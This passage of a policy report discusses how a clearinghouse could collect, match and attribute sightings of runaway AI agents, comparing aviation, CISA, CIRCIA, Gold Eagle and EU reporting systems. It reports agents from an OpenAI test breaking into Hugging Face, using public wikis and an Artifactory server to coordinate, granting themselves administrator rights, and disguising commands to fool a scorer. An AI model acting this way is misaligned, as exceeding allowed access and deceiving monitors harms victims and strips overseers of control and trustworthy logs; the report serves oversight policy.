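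A clearinghouse should record what kind of link it has found between reports, because "same phrase", "same credential", "same operator" and "same swarm" are different claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

### What each observer holds

A victim has the most detailed record of what agents did on its own systems, and this sometimes gives a hint of their purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the intruder had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. He concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". That fits agents looking for information, but a careful thief might do the same, and a victim's logs do not include the instructions the agents were given.

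A cloud host can usually connect an internet address to a paying customer, but that customer may be another victim. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took over and worked from a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The program was open to anyone on the internet. Fortune reports that Hugging Face later corrected its account to make clear that Modal itself had not been breached. Modal's records would have led an investigator to the customer, not to OpenAI.

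The model's developer may hold the prompts, the reasoning and the commands, which show what an agent was told to do and why it did something else. The number of logs to review can be daunting. Chaos Labs' *The swarm that wasn't supposed to exist* says, in its account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the company reviewed 7 billion logs. Having the logs also does not guarantee that anyone understands them. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to agents scanning its research network. The staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

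The logs may also be partly false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, but a false entry would mislead a human investigator just as well. Comparing a developer's logs with a victim's is one way to catch false entries.

If someone downloads a model and runs it on rented machines, the developer has no logs of what it does. The operator then holds most of the useful records, and the host may hold a few.

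Outside researchers can look across many websites at once, which no single victim or host can easily do, but they see only what the agents left in public. The researchers who published the wiki posts acknowledge that the agents' reasoning, which is internal to OpenAI, would probably reveal much more about motives. They found that 33 internet addresses related to OpenAI had visited the wiki on 26 June. This was good evidence that somebody at the company knew about the activity, but it did not show who had started the agents or with what instructions.

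### Why attribution usually needs private logs

Attributing agents to an operator means linking a trace to an internet address, the address to a customer, the customer to a particular run, and the run to its instructions. Public evidence often covers only the first links. The host has the customer's name, and the operator or developer has the rest. Agents on Tencent's cloud called themselves Claude, which shows that an agent's own statements are a poor substitute for this information.

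There are exceptions. The wiki researchers, for example, correctly identified OpenAI, but they had unusually rich material to work from, with thousands of posts and many carelessly chosen usernames.

A clearinghouse might not need to hold the private logs. It could send a host or developer a distinctive phrase, a file's digital fingerprint or the exact time of a request, and ask whether it appears in their records. Hugging Face and OpenAI did something like this by accident with the stolen credentials. But a company might answer "no" because it had searched badly, had already deleted the logs or did not want to say. The clearinghouse would need some way to check the answer, or at least a record of what the company had searched.

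### Telling a runaway swarm from a criminal one

Criminals and spies also use groups of agents, and a victim may struggle to distinguish those agents from ones that nobody told to attack. On 25 November 2026, Fetterman compared the OpenAI-linked swarm activity with early signs of agent use in real attacks. Much of the comparison concerns ARTEX, a freely available program for running several attacking agents together.

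A China-linked group ran the best-documented ARTEX campaign. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report on it by the security company CrowdStrike. Within 11 days in October, the group directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The agents shared what they learned and changed course when something blocked them, much as OpenAI's agents had. They also deliberately avoided machines with software that watches for intruders. Because a person was directing them, this was an attack, not a control incident.

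Fetterman lists three habits of the OpenAI swarm that may also appear in attack programs. The agents store results where they can find them later. They act in bursts, pausing while the model works out its next step. They also label themselves or their work in ways that can reveal how they have divided it up. These habits help a defender recognise a group of agents, but because attackers' agents may share them, they do little to show whether anyone ordered the activity.

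The infrastructure an agent uses helps show whether it escaped from a test or is working for an attacker. OpenAI's agents had to improvise with wikis and other public services. Attackers can mostly use servers set up for the purpose, which leave fewer visible traces. In *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, a Talos Takes podcast episode from 2 December, host Amy Ciminnisi said recent ARTEX campaigns had solved the constraints that the OpenAI swarm was working around. An agent that stores its notes on a chemistry teacher's wiki is therefore more likely to have escaped from a test than to be working for a professional criminal.

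This is only a rule of thumb. An amateur criminal might also use free public services, and an escaped agent with a stolen cloud account could rent proper servers. The comparison also uses runaway agents that became known because they were so visible, and less visible ones might look much more like ARTEX.

Instructions are much better evidence, and investigators can sometimes recover them from the attackers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from the computers of attackers who had been using commercial tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. A log in which someone asks for a break-in largely settles the question. For a suspected runaway agent, the equivalent is the operator's record of the task it was given.

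### Estimating what nobody saw

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control over AI has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, a rising count of sightings could mean that there are more runaway agents or that more people are looking for them. A clearinghouse would want an estimate of how many agents went unreported.

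Biologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check what share of it is marked. If a fifth is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Here is an invented example with agents. One observer logs 400 agents and another logs 300, and 60 agents are on both lists. The first observer therefore saw 60 of the second observer's 300 agents, or 20%. If the first observer saw 20% of all agents, the total is 400 / 0.20 = 2,000. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

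400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

Together the observers saw 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different agents, so by this estimate they missed 1,360.

The estimate depends heavily on how many matches the analysts recognise. If they recognise only 30 of the 60, the estimate doubles to 4,000, even though the number of agents hasn't changed. The method also relies on three assumptions, all of which may well be false for agents.

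The observers have to be independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more or less likely than any other agent to be on the second. The volunteers of September 2026 were not independent, because many of them started from the same published wiki posts and so tended to find the same places. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. With 120 agents in common instead of 60, the estimate would fall to 1,000. If the observers watch entirely different places, the estimate will be too large. For example, if one studies wikis and the other studies cloud accounts, their lists may hardly overlap even if together they have seen most of the agents.

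The matching also has to be correct. Unlike a marked fish, an agent can change its name between websites, which causes analysts to miss matches and overestimate the total. Agents with the same task and similar names can produce false matches and an underestimate. It also isn't obvious what to count, since a name, a run of a model and a set of cooperating runs could each reasonably be called an agent. Counting affected websites or separate swarms would give a number that is less impressive but probably more reliable.

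Finally, the population has to stay roughly the same while both observers are looking. Agents often run for hours or days and then stop. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI started additional sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and by the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the METR team identified. Suppose 2,000 agents are running at any time, and half are replaced between the first observer's search and the second's. About 200 of the first observer's 400 agents would be gone, and the expected overlap would fall from 60 to 30. The estimate would be 4,000, although only 3,000 agents existed over the whole period.

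Analysts can reduce some of these errors by comparing observers who worked in the same week and by giving a range instead of a single figure. They cannot correct for agents that neither observer could have seen. If a thousand more agents were running on private servers, neither list would change and the formula would still give 2,000.

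## Why people report to some bodies and not to others

A clearinghouse can match only the reports people send it, and most people who notice something odd are free to keep it to themselves. Whether they report depends largely on whether they trust the clearinghouse to protect them, use the report and reply. A reporter may expect one of these without the others. For example, a company may be sure that an agency will keep its name secret but doubt that anyone there will read the report.

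### The parts of trust

Wei and Heim call a system confidential if a few trusted people know who sent a report, and anonymous if only the reporter knows. Fear of being identified is a main reason individuals don't report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also makes reports harder to follow up, because analysts can't ask the reporter for missing evidence, such as the rest of a server log.

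Even if nobody leaks a report, it can still expose its author to punishment or lawsuits. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. Companies have similar fears, and some keep fewer records to limit what a court could see. Missing records would be especially harmful for sightings of agents, because attribution usually depends on the operator's records.

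A promise not to punish is easier to believe from a body that has no power to punish. Regulators may also have a reason not to invite reports, because receiving many can make them look bad. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that aviation works because operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

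Feedback gives people a reason to report a second time. It can be a direct reply, a published warning or a visible repair.

Finally, people need to know where to report. A European Commission poll found that consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The owner of a small wiki would probably turn first to the company that hosts it. One remedy is a single contact point for many kinds of report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for instance, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the responsible agency.

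### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The usual model for a trusted reporting body is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS*, a defence of confidential reporting, traces the system to an accident on 1 December 1974. TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington when it hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

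The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon concluded that pilots would not confide in an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the system in April 1976 and still runs it, mostly with the FAA's money. Pilots' unions and other aviation groups helped design the system and then recommended it to their members.

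The report form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event into one record, and may phone the reporter. They then send back the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved, and destroy the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database.

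The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two exceptions, in which NASA passes on reports with the names attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the national accident investigators.

The FAA promises not to use any other report, or information derived from one, to punish anybody. It can still hear of a violation from another source and investigate, as AOPA's *NASA reports*, a guide from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reminds readers. A pilot who has the stamped strip then escapes a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

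- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule. The waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it does not protect the pilot from a private lawsuit.

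The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Anyone may report, but at least 92% of the reports in February 2026 came from pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

Most aviation reports reach NASA through airlines. A pilot fills in a familiar form from the airline's own reporting scheme, and the airline forwards a copy to the national system. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 reports that year, 85% of them forwarded this way. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year.

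NASA has issued about one safety alert for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns users that it does not verify reports. Even a good reporting system does not guarantee that others will deal with a hazard. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* (2026) describes long-standing weaknesses in safety management around Reagan National Airport that the FAA and the US Army had not adequately identified and addressed before a midair collision in January 2025.

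### Whether the comparison with pilots holds

The aviation model has already failed to transfer to railways, which are much closer to aviation than AI is. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, with nearly identical forms, and expected it to receive about 4,000 reports in 2025. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. One likely reason so few joined is that a railroad has to sign an agreement before its staff are covered, whereas the FAA's promise applies to pilots whatever their employer thinks.

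A website owner who sees an agent differs from a pilot in more basic ways. A pilot is identifiable, holds a licence and knows the possible penalty for a mistake, so the protection that comes with reporting is worth half an hour on a form. The retired teacher with the gardening forum has no licence to lose, so immunity gives her no reason to report. She may also not realise there is anything to report. Pilots are trained to recognise errors such as descending too early, but the moderator of the German wiki thought the agents' posts were spam.

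The teacher would probably report to a body that offered practical help, because she wants to know what the posts are, whether they are dangerous and how to stop them. Confidentiality would matter more to an organisation such as the dental clinic, which might have to explain to patients and regulators how an intruder got in.

The closest counterpart to a pilot is an engineer at an AI company who sees the company's agents overstep their limits. Like a pilot, the engineer understands the event and has something to lose. But the main threat comes from the employer, so a regulator's promise to waive its own penalties would not stop the engineer from being fired. The railway scheme protects workers from their employers because the employers have signed up to it. In aviation, unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has virtually no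 unions.

The FAA can offer pilots who report a waiver because it controls the penalties they fear most. If an AI company reports that its agent entered another company's servers, prosecutors, regulators in several countries and the victim could all take action, and no single body controls all of those penalties. The worst events might also be excluded from any similar waiver, as crimes and accidents are in aviation. SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing agent incidents, is modeled on NASA's system but gives companies that report no formal legal protection, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

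Even NASA's method of protecting reporters, which is to remove names and destroy the original reports, would cause trouble. A pilot's story is still useful without names, but analysts match sightings of agents by exact phrases, internet addresses and logs, sometimes months later. Without the originals, they could not search old reports for a newly discovered phrase. The forum's web address is also an essential detail that could help identify who sent the report. A clearinghouse for sightings could therefore promise confidentiality but usually not anonymity, which is a weaker promise than NASA makes.

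### A bystander's report in Wei and Heim's framework

In their November 2025 framework, Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven design choices. Of the 30 earlier publications on AI incident reporting they checked, only three discussed all seven choices, and 21 didn't mention whether reporters would be anonymous. Here is how the choices might look for the teacher's report.

| Design choice | Options in the framework | A sensible choice for the teacher |
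|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning, since nobody yet knows who is responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Various pairings of users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies and governments | A member of the public writes to an agency or a private database, because the operator is unknown |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Left blank for analysts to fill in |
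| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazard exposed to the outside world, near miss or harm | Also left blank, since she can't see what else the agents did |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask for the server log |
| Action afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with the web host and likely operator, and a public warning without her name |

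The blanks matter because many systems use the type and severity of an event to decide whether to accept a report, so they would reject the teacher's. Sidhu and colleagues find little work on helping members of the public report events despite limited technical knowledge.

The framework also has no separate entry for replying to the reporter, and Wei and Heim leave trust and communication with reporters outside their scope. For a bystander who faces no legal risk, the reply may be the most important part of the design.

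### Compulsory and voluntary reporting

A body with a stronger mandate can force people to report, but they may tell it as little as possible. People may be franker with a body that relies on voluntary reports, but those with the most to hide are unlikely to come forward.

There is good evidence that requiring reports by law can work. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from device manufacturers, which must send them by law. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches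 fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Companies that report only because they must can exploit loopholes to avoid admitting problems. When rules on safety defects were vague, US carmakers gave regulators misleading answers and denied that defects existed. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. A company could similarly describe an agent's break-in as a test that slightly exceeded its limits.

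Another objection is that compulsory schemes mostly cover serious harm, which is rare. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls the existing duties to report AI incidents narrow and fragmented. Some researchers would extend compulsory reporting to every incident and near miss, which could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would make more work for both reporters and recipients. For agents, analysts would also receive many more false alarms.

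Some schemes combine compulsion with protection. Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory in EU aviation but also provides for non-punitive treatment and the removal of identities. For AI, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity, with legal protection or credit from regulators for companies that disclose near misses. The United States also combines the two in aviation, with NASA's voluntary scheme running alongside compulsory accident reporting. The NASA scheme's waiver is valuable only because the FAA punishes pilots. An AI company that expects no penalty for staying silent has little reason to want immunity.

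Even operators who are compelled to report, and protected when they do, can report only what they know. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Even a severe penalty could not make the freelancer who abandoned the translation agent report what they did not know. Bystanders can report some of what operators miss, but punishing them for failing to recognise an agent would make little sense.

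A clearinghouse would therefore probably need compulsory reports from operators and voluntary ones from everyone else. A bystander's report could then reveal an event that an operator should have reported and didn't. Telling the regulator may make operators more guarded with the clearinghouse, but keeping quiet means they can ignore their duty to report. NASA handles a similar conflict by announcing in advance which reports it will pass on with names attached, so pilots know what isn't protected before they write.

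## Cybersecurity agencies: CISA and national response teams

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already takes voluntary reports about computer security from anyone, and Congress has told it to require reports from some companies. CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, defend theirs. Many other countries have a similar agency or a national response team, and these bodies have exchanged reports for decades.

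### Voluntary reports and the AI playbook

CISA has a web form for reporting cyber incidents and software vulnerabilities. It also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) covers the AI-related reports that partners might send and what CISA staff do with them. On paper, the staff do most of what a clearinghouse does. They combine each report with others, check it, anonymise it and add what they know from elsewhere. They can then notify victims, warn other companies or disrupt an attacker's infrastructure.

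Several items on the playbook's checklist would help with sightings of agents. They include internet addresses and times, whether the reporter learned of the event directly, and how confident they are. Others cover the model's name, version and developer, any agent platforms in use, and the outside systems the model may have been able to reach. CISA accepts incomplete reports, and people outside the partnership can email theirs. "Suspicious activity" is one of the options, so the retired teacher with the gardening forum could send a report without claiming that anyone had attacked her.

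The rest of the checklist would suit her less well. It has many questions about the attacker's identity, tools and techniques, but nowhere to note that an agent may have acted without instructions. CISA also excludes AI safety topics from the playbook, describing them as "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", and tells people to handle them through their own procedures. The playbook would therefore cover an agent that broke into a factory's network, but probably not the factory's own agent moving machinery without permission if nobody had broken in.

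CISA wrote the playbook more than a year before outsiders began noticing runaway agents, and promised to update it periodically. It has since helped write the October 2026 practices that define a control incident, so it clearly knows about the problem. But those practices are voluntary advice and do not change what CISA has the legal authority to collect.

### The law that protects people who share

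Companies that report to CISA rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the problem the law was meant to solve. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices. Companies at the time had reasons not to share information, because doing so could expose their secrets to competitors or lead to antitrust trouble and shareholder lawsuits.

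The 2015 law removes some of these risks. The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests, and regulators cannot use it against the company in enforcement proceedings. A company that shares through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels is also protected from lawsuits over the sharing. If an AI company reported that its agent had entered another company's servers, the law might stop someone from suing over the report, but the victim could still sue over the break-in.

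The protections also apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is, roughly, information needed to identify a threat to a computer system, such as malicious scanning or a way around a security control. The stolen credentials and network addresses from the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. Four hundred strange posts on an open forum might not, since it is hard to say what system they threaten. The agents' written reasoning is difficult to classify because some of it describes methods of attack, but much of it is about the task and the scorer, which may be what an investigator needs to read.

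CISA says the law covers AI-related information only if it fits one of these two categories. CNAS adds that the Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the law in November 2025 without mentioning AI, which leaves companies unsure what they can safely share.

They are also unsure how long the law will last. It expired at the end of September 2025 and stayed lapsed for more than six weeks. It lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, at the start of November, the latest extension was due to run out on 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says any long-term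 renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

One legislative staffer quoted by CNAS guessed that losing the law would cut the flow of cyber threat information by 80–90%, though CNAS expects some sharing to continue under existing contracts. Even a company that doubts that figure may hesitate to share, because the easiest advice for its lawyers to give is to wait if they cannot tell whether a report sent next month will be protected.

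### Compulsory reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This requirement starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, so reporting under the act remains voluntary.

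The proposed rule defines a reportable incident by the harm it does to the reporting company's own information systems. The incident has to endanger a system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. It also has to have one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- disruption to the company's business
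- unauthorised access by way of a supplier, such as a cloud provider.

A near miss would not count, however alarming.

Under this definition, the duty to report falls on the victim. If the rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered both Hugging Face and OpenAI, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the break-in. OpenAI would not have had to report that its agents were responsible, because the agents had broken into someone else's servers. It might have had to report what the agents did on its own network, where some of them made themselves administrators. But its lawyers could have argued that the damage was not substantial, or that a company's own agents do not act "without lawful authority" on the company's own computers.

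CIRCIA gives CISA a power that the independent investigators of 2026 lacked. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report an incident, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena. But it can use this power only on companies covered by the rule, and only for incidents they should have reported. It could not use it to ask an AI company whether a phrase found on a wiki appears in its logs.

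### Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and coordinate repairs. The order does not assign it to collect sightings of AI agents. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

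The clearinghouse does not really belong to CISA either. The order directs the Treasury Secretary to form it within 30 days and to consult CISA's director, among other officials. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not yet said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September the law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), was describing the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers.

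Gold Eagle was created because AI models can now find software flaws much faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may spend money finding the same flaw. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, a senior official says the aim is to avoid wasting resources on duplicate scans and repairs. A joint team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws to fix first.

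CISA handles the public-facing part of Gold Eagle. In mid-August it released a tool that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Jamison (2026) writes in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that reports that meet the requirements open a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything.

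None of this covers sightings of agents. Wiley's lawyers point out that even an ordinary cyberattack in progress has to go through the existing incident channels. The agents that used OpenAI's Artifactory server as a message board were exploiting a software flaw. Gold Eagle could have taken a report of the flaw, warned other Artifactory users and helped distribute a repair, but it had no reason to record that hundreds of agents were exchanging notes. A body that tracked only flaws would have considered the matter closed when OpenAI had the flaw fixed, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages.

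The executive order mentions AI agents once, in a section on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use agents to take data unlawfully. The section is written for cases where a person is behind the agent, so it would cover the thief who robbed the dental clinic but not the abandoned translation agent.

The three invented cases would fare like this in the US system:

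| Case | Voluntary report to CISA | Proposed CIRCIA rule | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange posts on the gardening forum | Possible, as suspicious activity | No, because a hobby forum is not critical infrastructure | No, unless the posts reveal a flaw in the forum's software |
| Thief's agent copies the dental clinic's records | Yes | Probably not, because the rule exempts most small businesses | Only the flaw that the agent used |
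| Abandoned agent copies itself onto rented servers | Possible, but nobody has attacked the hosts | No | No |

The administration could widen Gold Eagle's remit with another order, without new legislation. But the technology might not work for sightings of AI agents. Reports of the same software flaw normally name the same program, and an engineer can test each one by reproducing the flaw. Sightings of the same swarm would be harder to match and verify, because they may come from different websites and share only an odd phrase, and nobody can rerun the event.

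It is also early to judge how well Gold Eagle does its present job. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws, and promised coordination at a speed and scale "never seen before". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 law, and a senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

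### CISA's staff and its place in the government

CISA lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, in 2025. The administration argued that the agency had strayed into policing speech and needed to return to its core work of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. Collecting sightings of odd but harmless agents is far from that core work as the administration defines it.

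The agency's leadership is also temporary. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reported that Andersen, the acting director, had won praise for his work, but that his legal time limit was running out and the White House had not named a permanent director. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) describes an internal memo in which Andersen told senior leaders to consider a set of new priorities, including partnerships and risk assessments, in every decision. He had already called in August for "ruthless prioritization" of the flaws that AI systems were finding. An agency that has to work this way is unlikely to have someone spend an afternoon on a gardening forum, which a clearinghouse would need to do.

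CISA's new advisory council, ANCHOR-CI, brings the agency together with the owners of critical infrastructure but gives them no liability protection. Companies can still share threat indicators under the protection of the 2015 law while it remains in force. But a company's frank account of what its agents did last week may include a lot that isn't a threat indicator, so the lack of protection could discourage the kind of discussion the council might otherwise be good for.

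On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force, which has its own process for receiving reports. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators if it left out CISA, which already works with them.

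The task force, however, says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, and having one office coordinate could spare companies from dealing with several agencies. The administration also plans an information sharing centre for AI. CISA is part of Gold Eagle and helped write the October practices, so it still has a role in AI security. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that on 3 December the agency described intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure and issued advice on containing them.

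That warning is good evidence of CISA's technical capacity, since the agency must have had information from several victims to write it. It is weaker evidence that CISA could tell whether two sightings involved the same agents. That is harder than seeing the same kind of attack in many places, and the developer often holds the proof in records that CISA has no general right to see. For example, CNAS notes that in 2025 Anthropic caught, through its own monitoring, a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign.

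CISA has a strong mandate for break-ins but a weak one for anything else. It could accept the teacher's email, but no law or published agreement makes it responsible for harmless agent behaviour. Trust in the agency is harder to judge because it varies so much among those who might report to it. Large companies know CISA and have a long record of sharing with it, and they are asking Congress to let them continue. The teacher may never have heard of it. It helps that CISA has few powers to punish an AI company that shares with it, but the company would be sharing under a law that keeps expiring.

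### How national response teams exchange reports

Outside the United States, a national computer emergency response team (CERT), also known as a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually does this job. EU law requires every member state to have at least one. These teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions belong to the CSIRTs network, and ENISA provides its secretariat.

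The EU's current rules, set by the NIS2 directive of 2022, require a company in a covered sector to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities that received the report must inform those countries and ENISA. The company must also state in the early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. An answer of "no" gives analysts a small hint that nobody ordered the event, which is more than they would learn from CISA's checklist.

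NIS2 also allows voluntary reports of cyber threats and near misses, including from organisations that have no duty to report. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, whether or not somebody prevented it. An agent's failed attempt to use a stolen key would fit this definition, though it would not meet the threshold in the proposed US rule. But the definition covers only computer systems and data, and national teams may handle compulsory reports first, so a person reporting an odd wiki could wait a long time for a response.

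Helmut Leitner in Austria ran several of the wikis that OpenAI's agents used. He could have written to the Austrian response team, which could have asked its German counterpart whether it had seen the same posts. If both teams had entered the posts in MISP, an open-source platform that many response teams use to share threat data, the software could have flagged matching details automatically. The teams could therefore have found the link, but nobody reported the posts to them because the moderator of DseWiki thought they were spam.

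Beyond the EU, response teams rely on FIRST, a global association founded in 1990 with hundreds of member teams from governments, companies and universities. FIRST has no authority over any of them. Its main value is that a team in one country can find a known contact in another, and that both follow the same conventions. The best known of these is the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells the recipient of a report how far it may travel:

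- Red is for the named recipients only.
- Amber allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with clients who need to know.
- Green allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- Clear puts no limit on sharing.

The Traffic Light Protocol would suit a clearinghouse well, because a victim could send its full server log under a red label and let the analysts circulate a cleaned version under a green one. But if ten victims in ten countries each send their national team a log marked red, no analyst may compare the ten logs, so no one would find the shared phrase that links them. The protocol also depends on good faith, because its labels are not contractually binding.

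### What Britain's agency could see in November

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

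This is close to the combined picture that a clearinghouse should produce, with a trend, a start date, a likely cause and advice that a small company can follow. The NCSC could say all this because it had been watching ordinary attacks for years and knew their earlier level. It would find it much harder to say the same about runaway agents, because it has no earlier level to compare them with and a British company that sees fast, persistent scanning in its logs will naturally report an attack. Agents that nobody had told to attack could therefore have caused some of the events in the November trend, although the tools and resold accounts suggest that people were behind most of it.

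### The Medicare breach as a test

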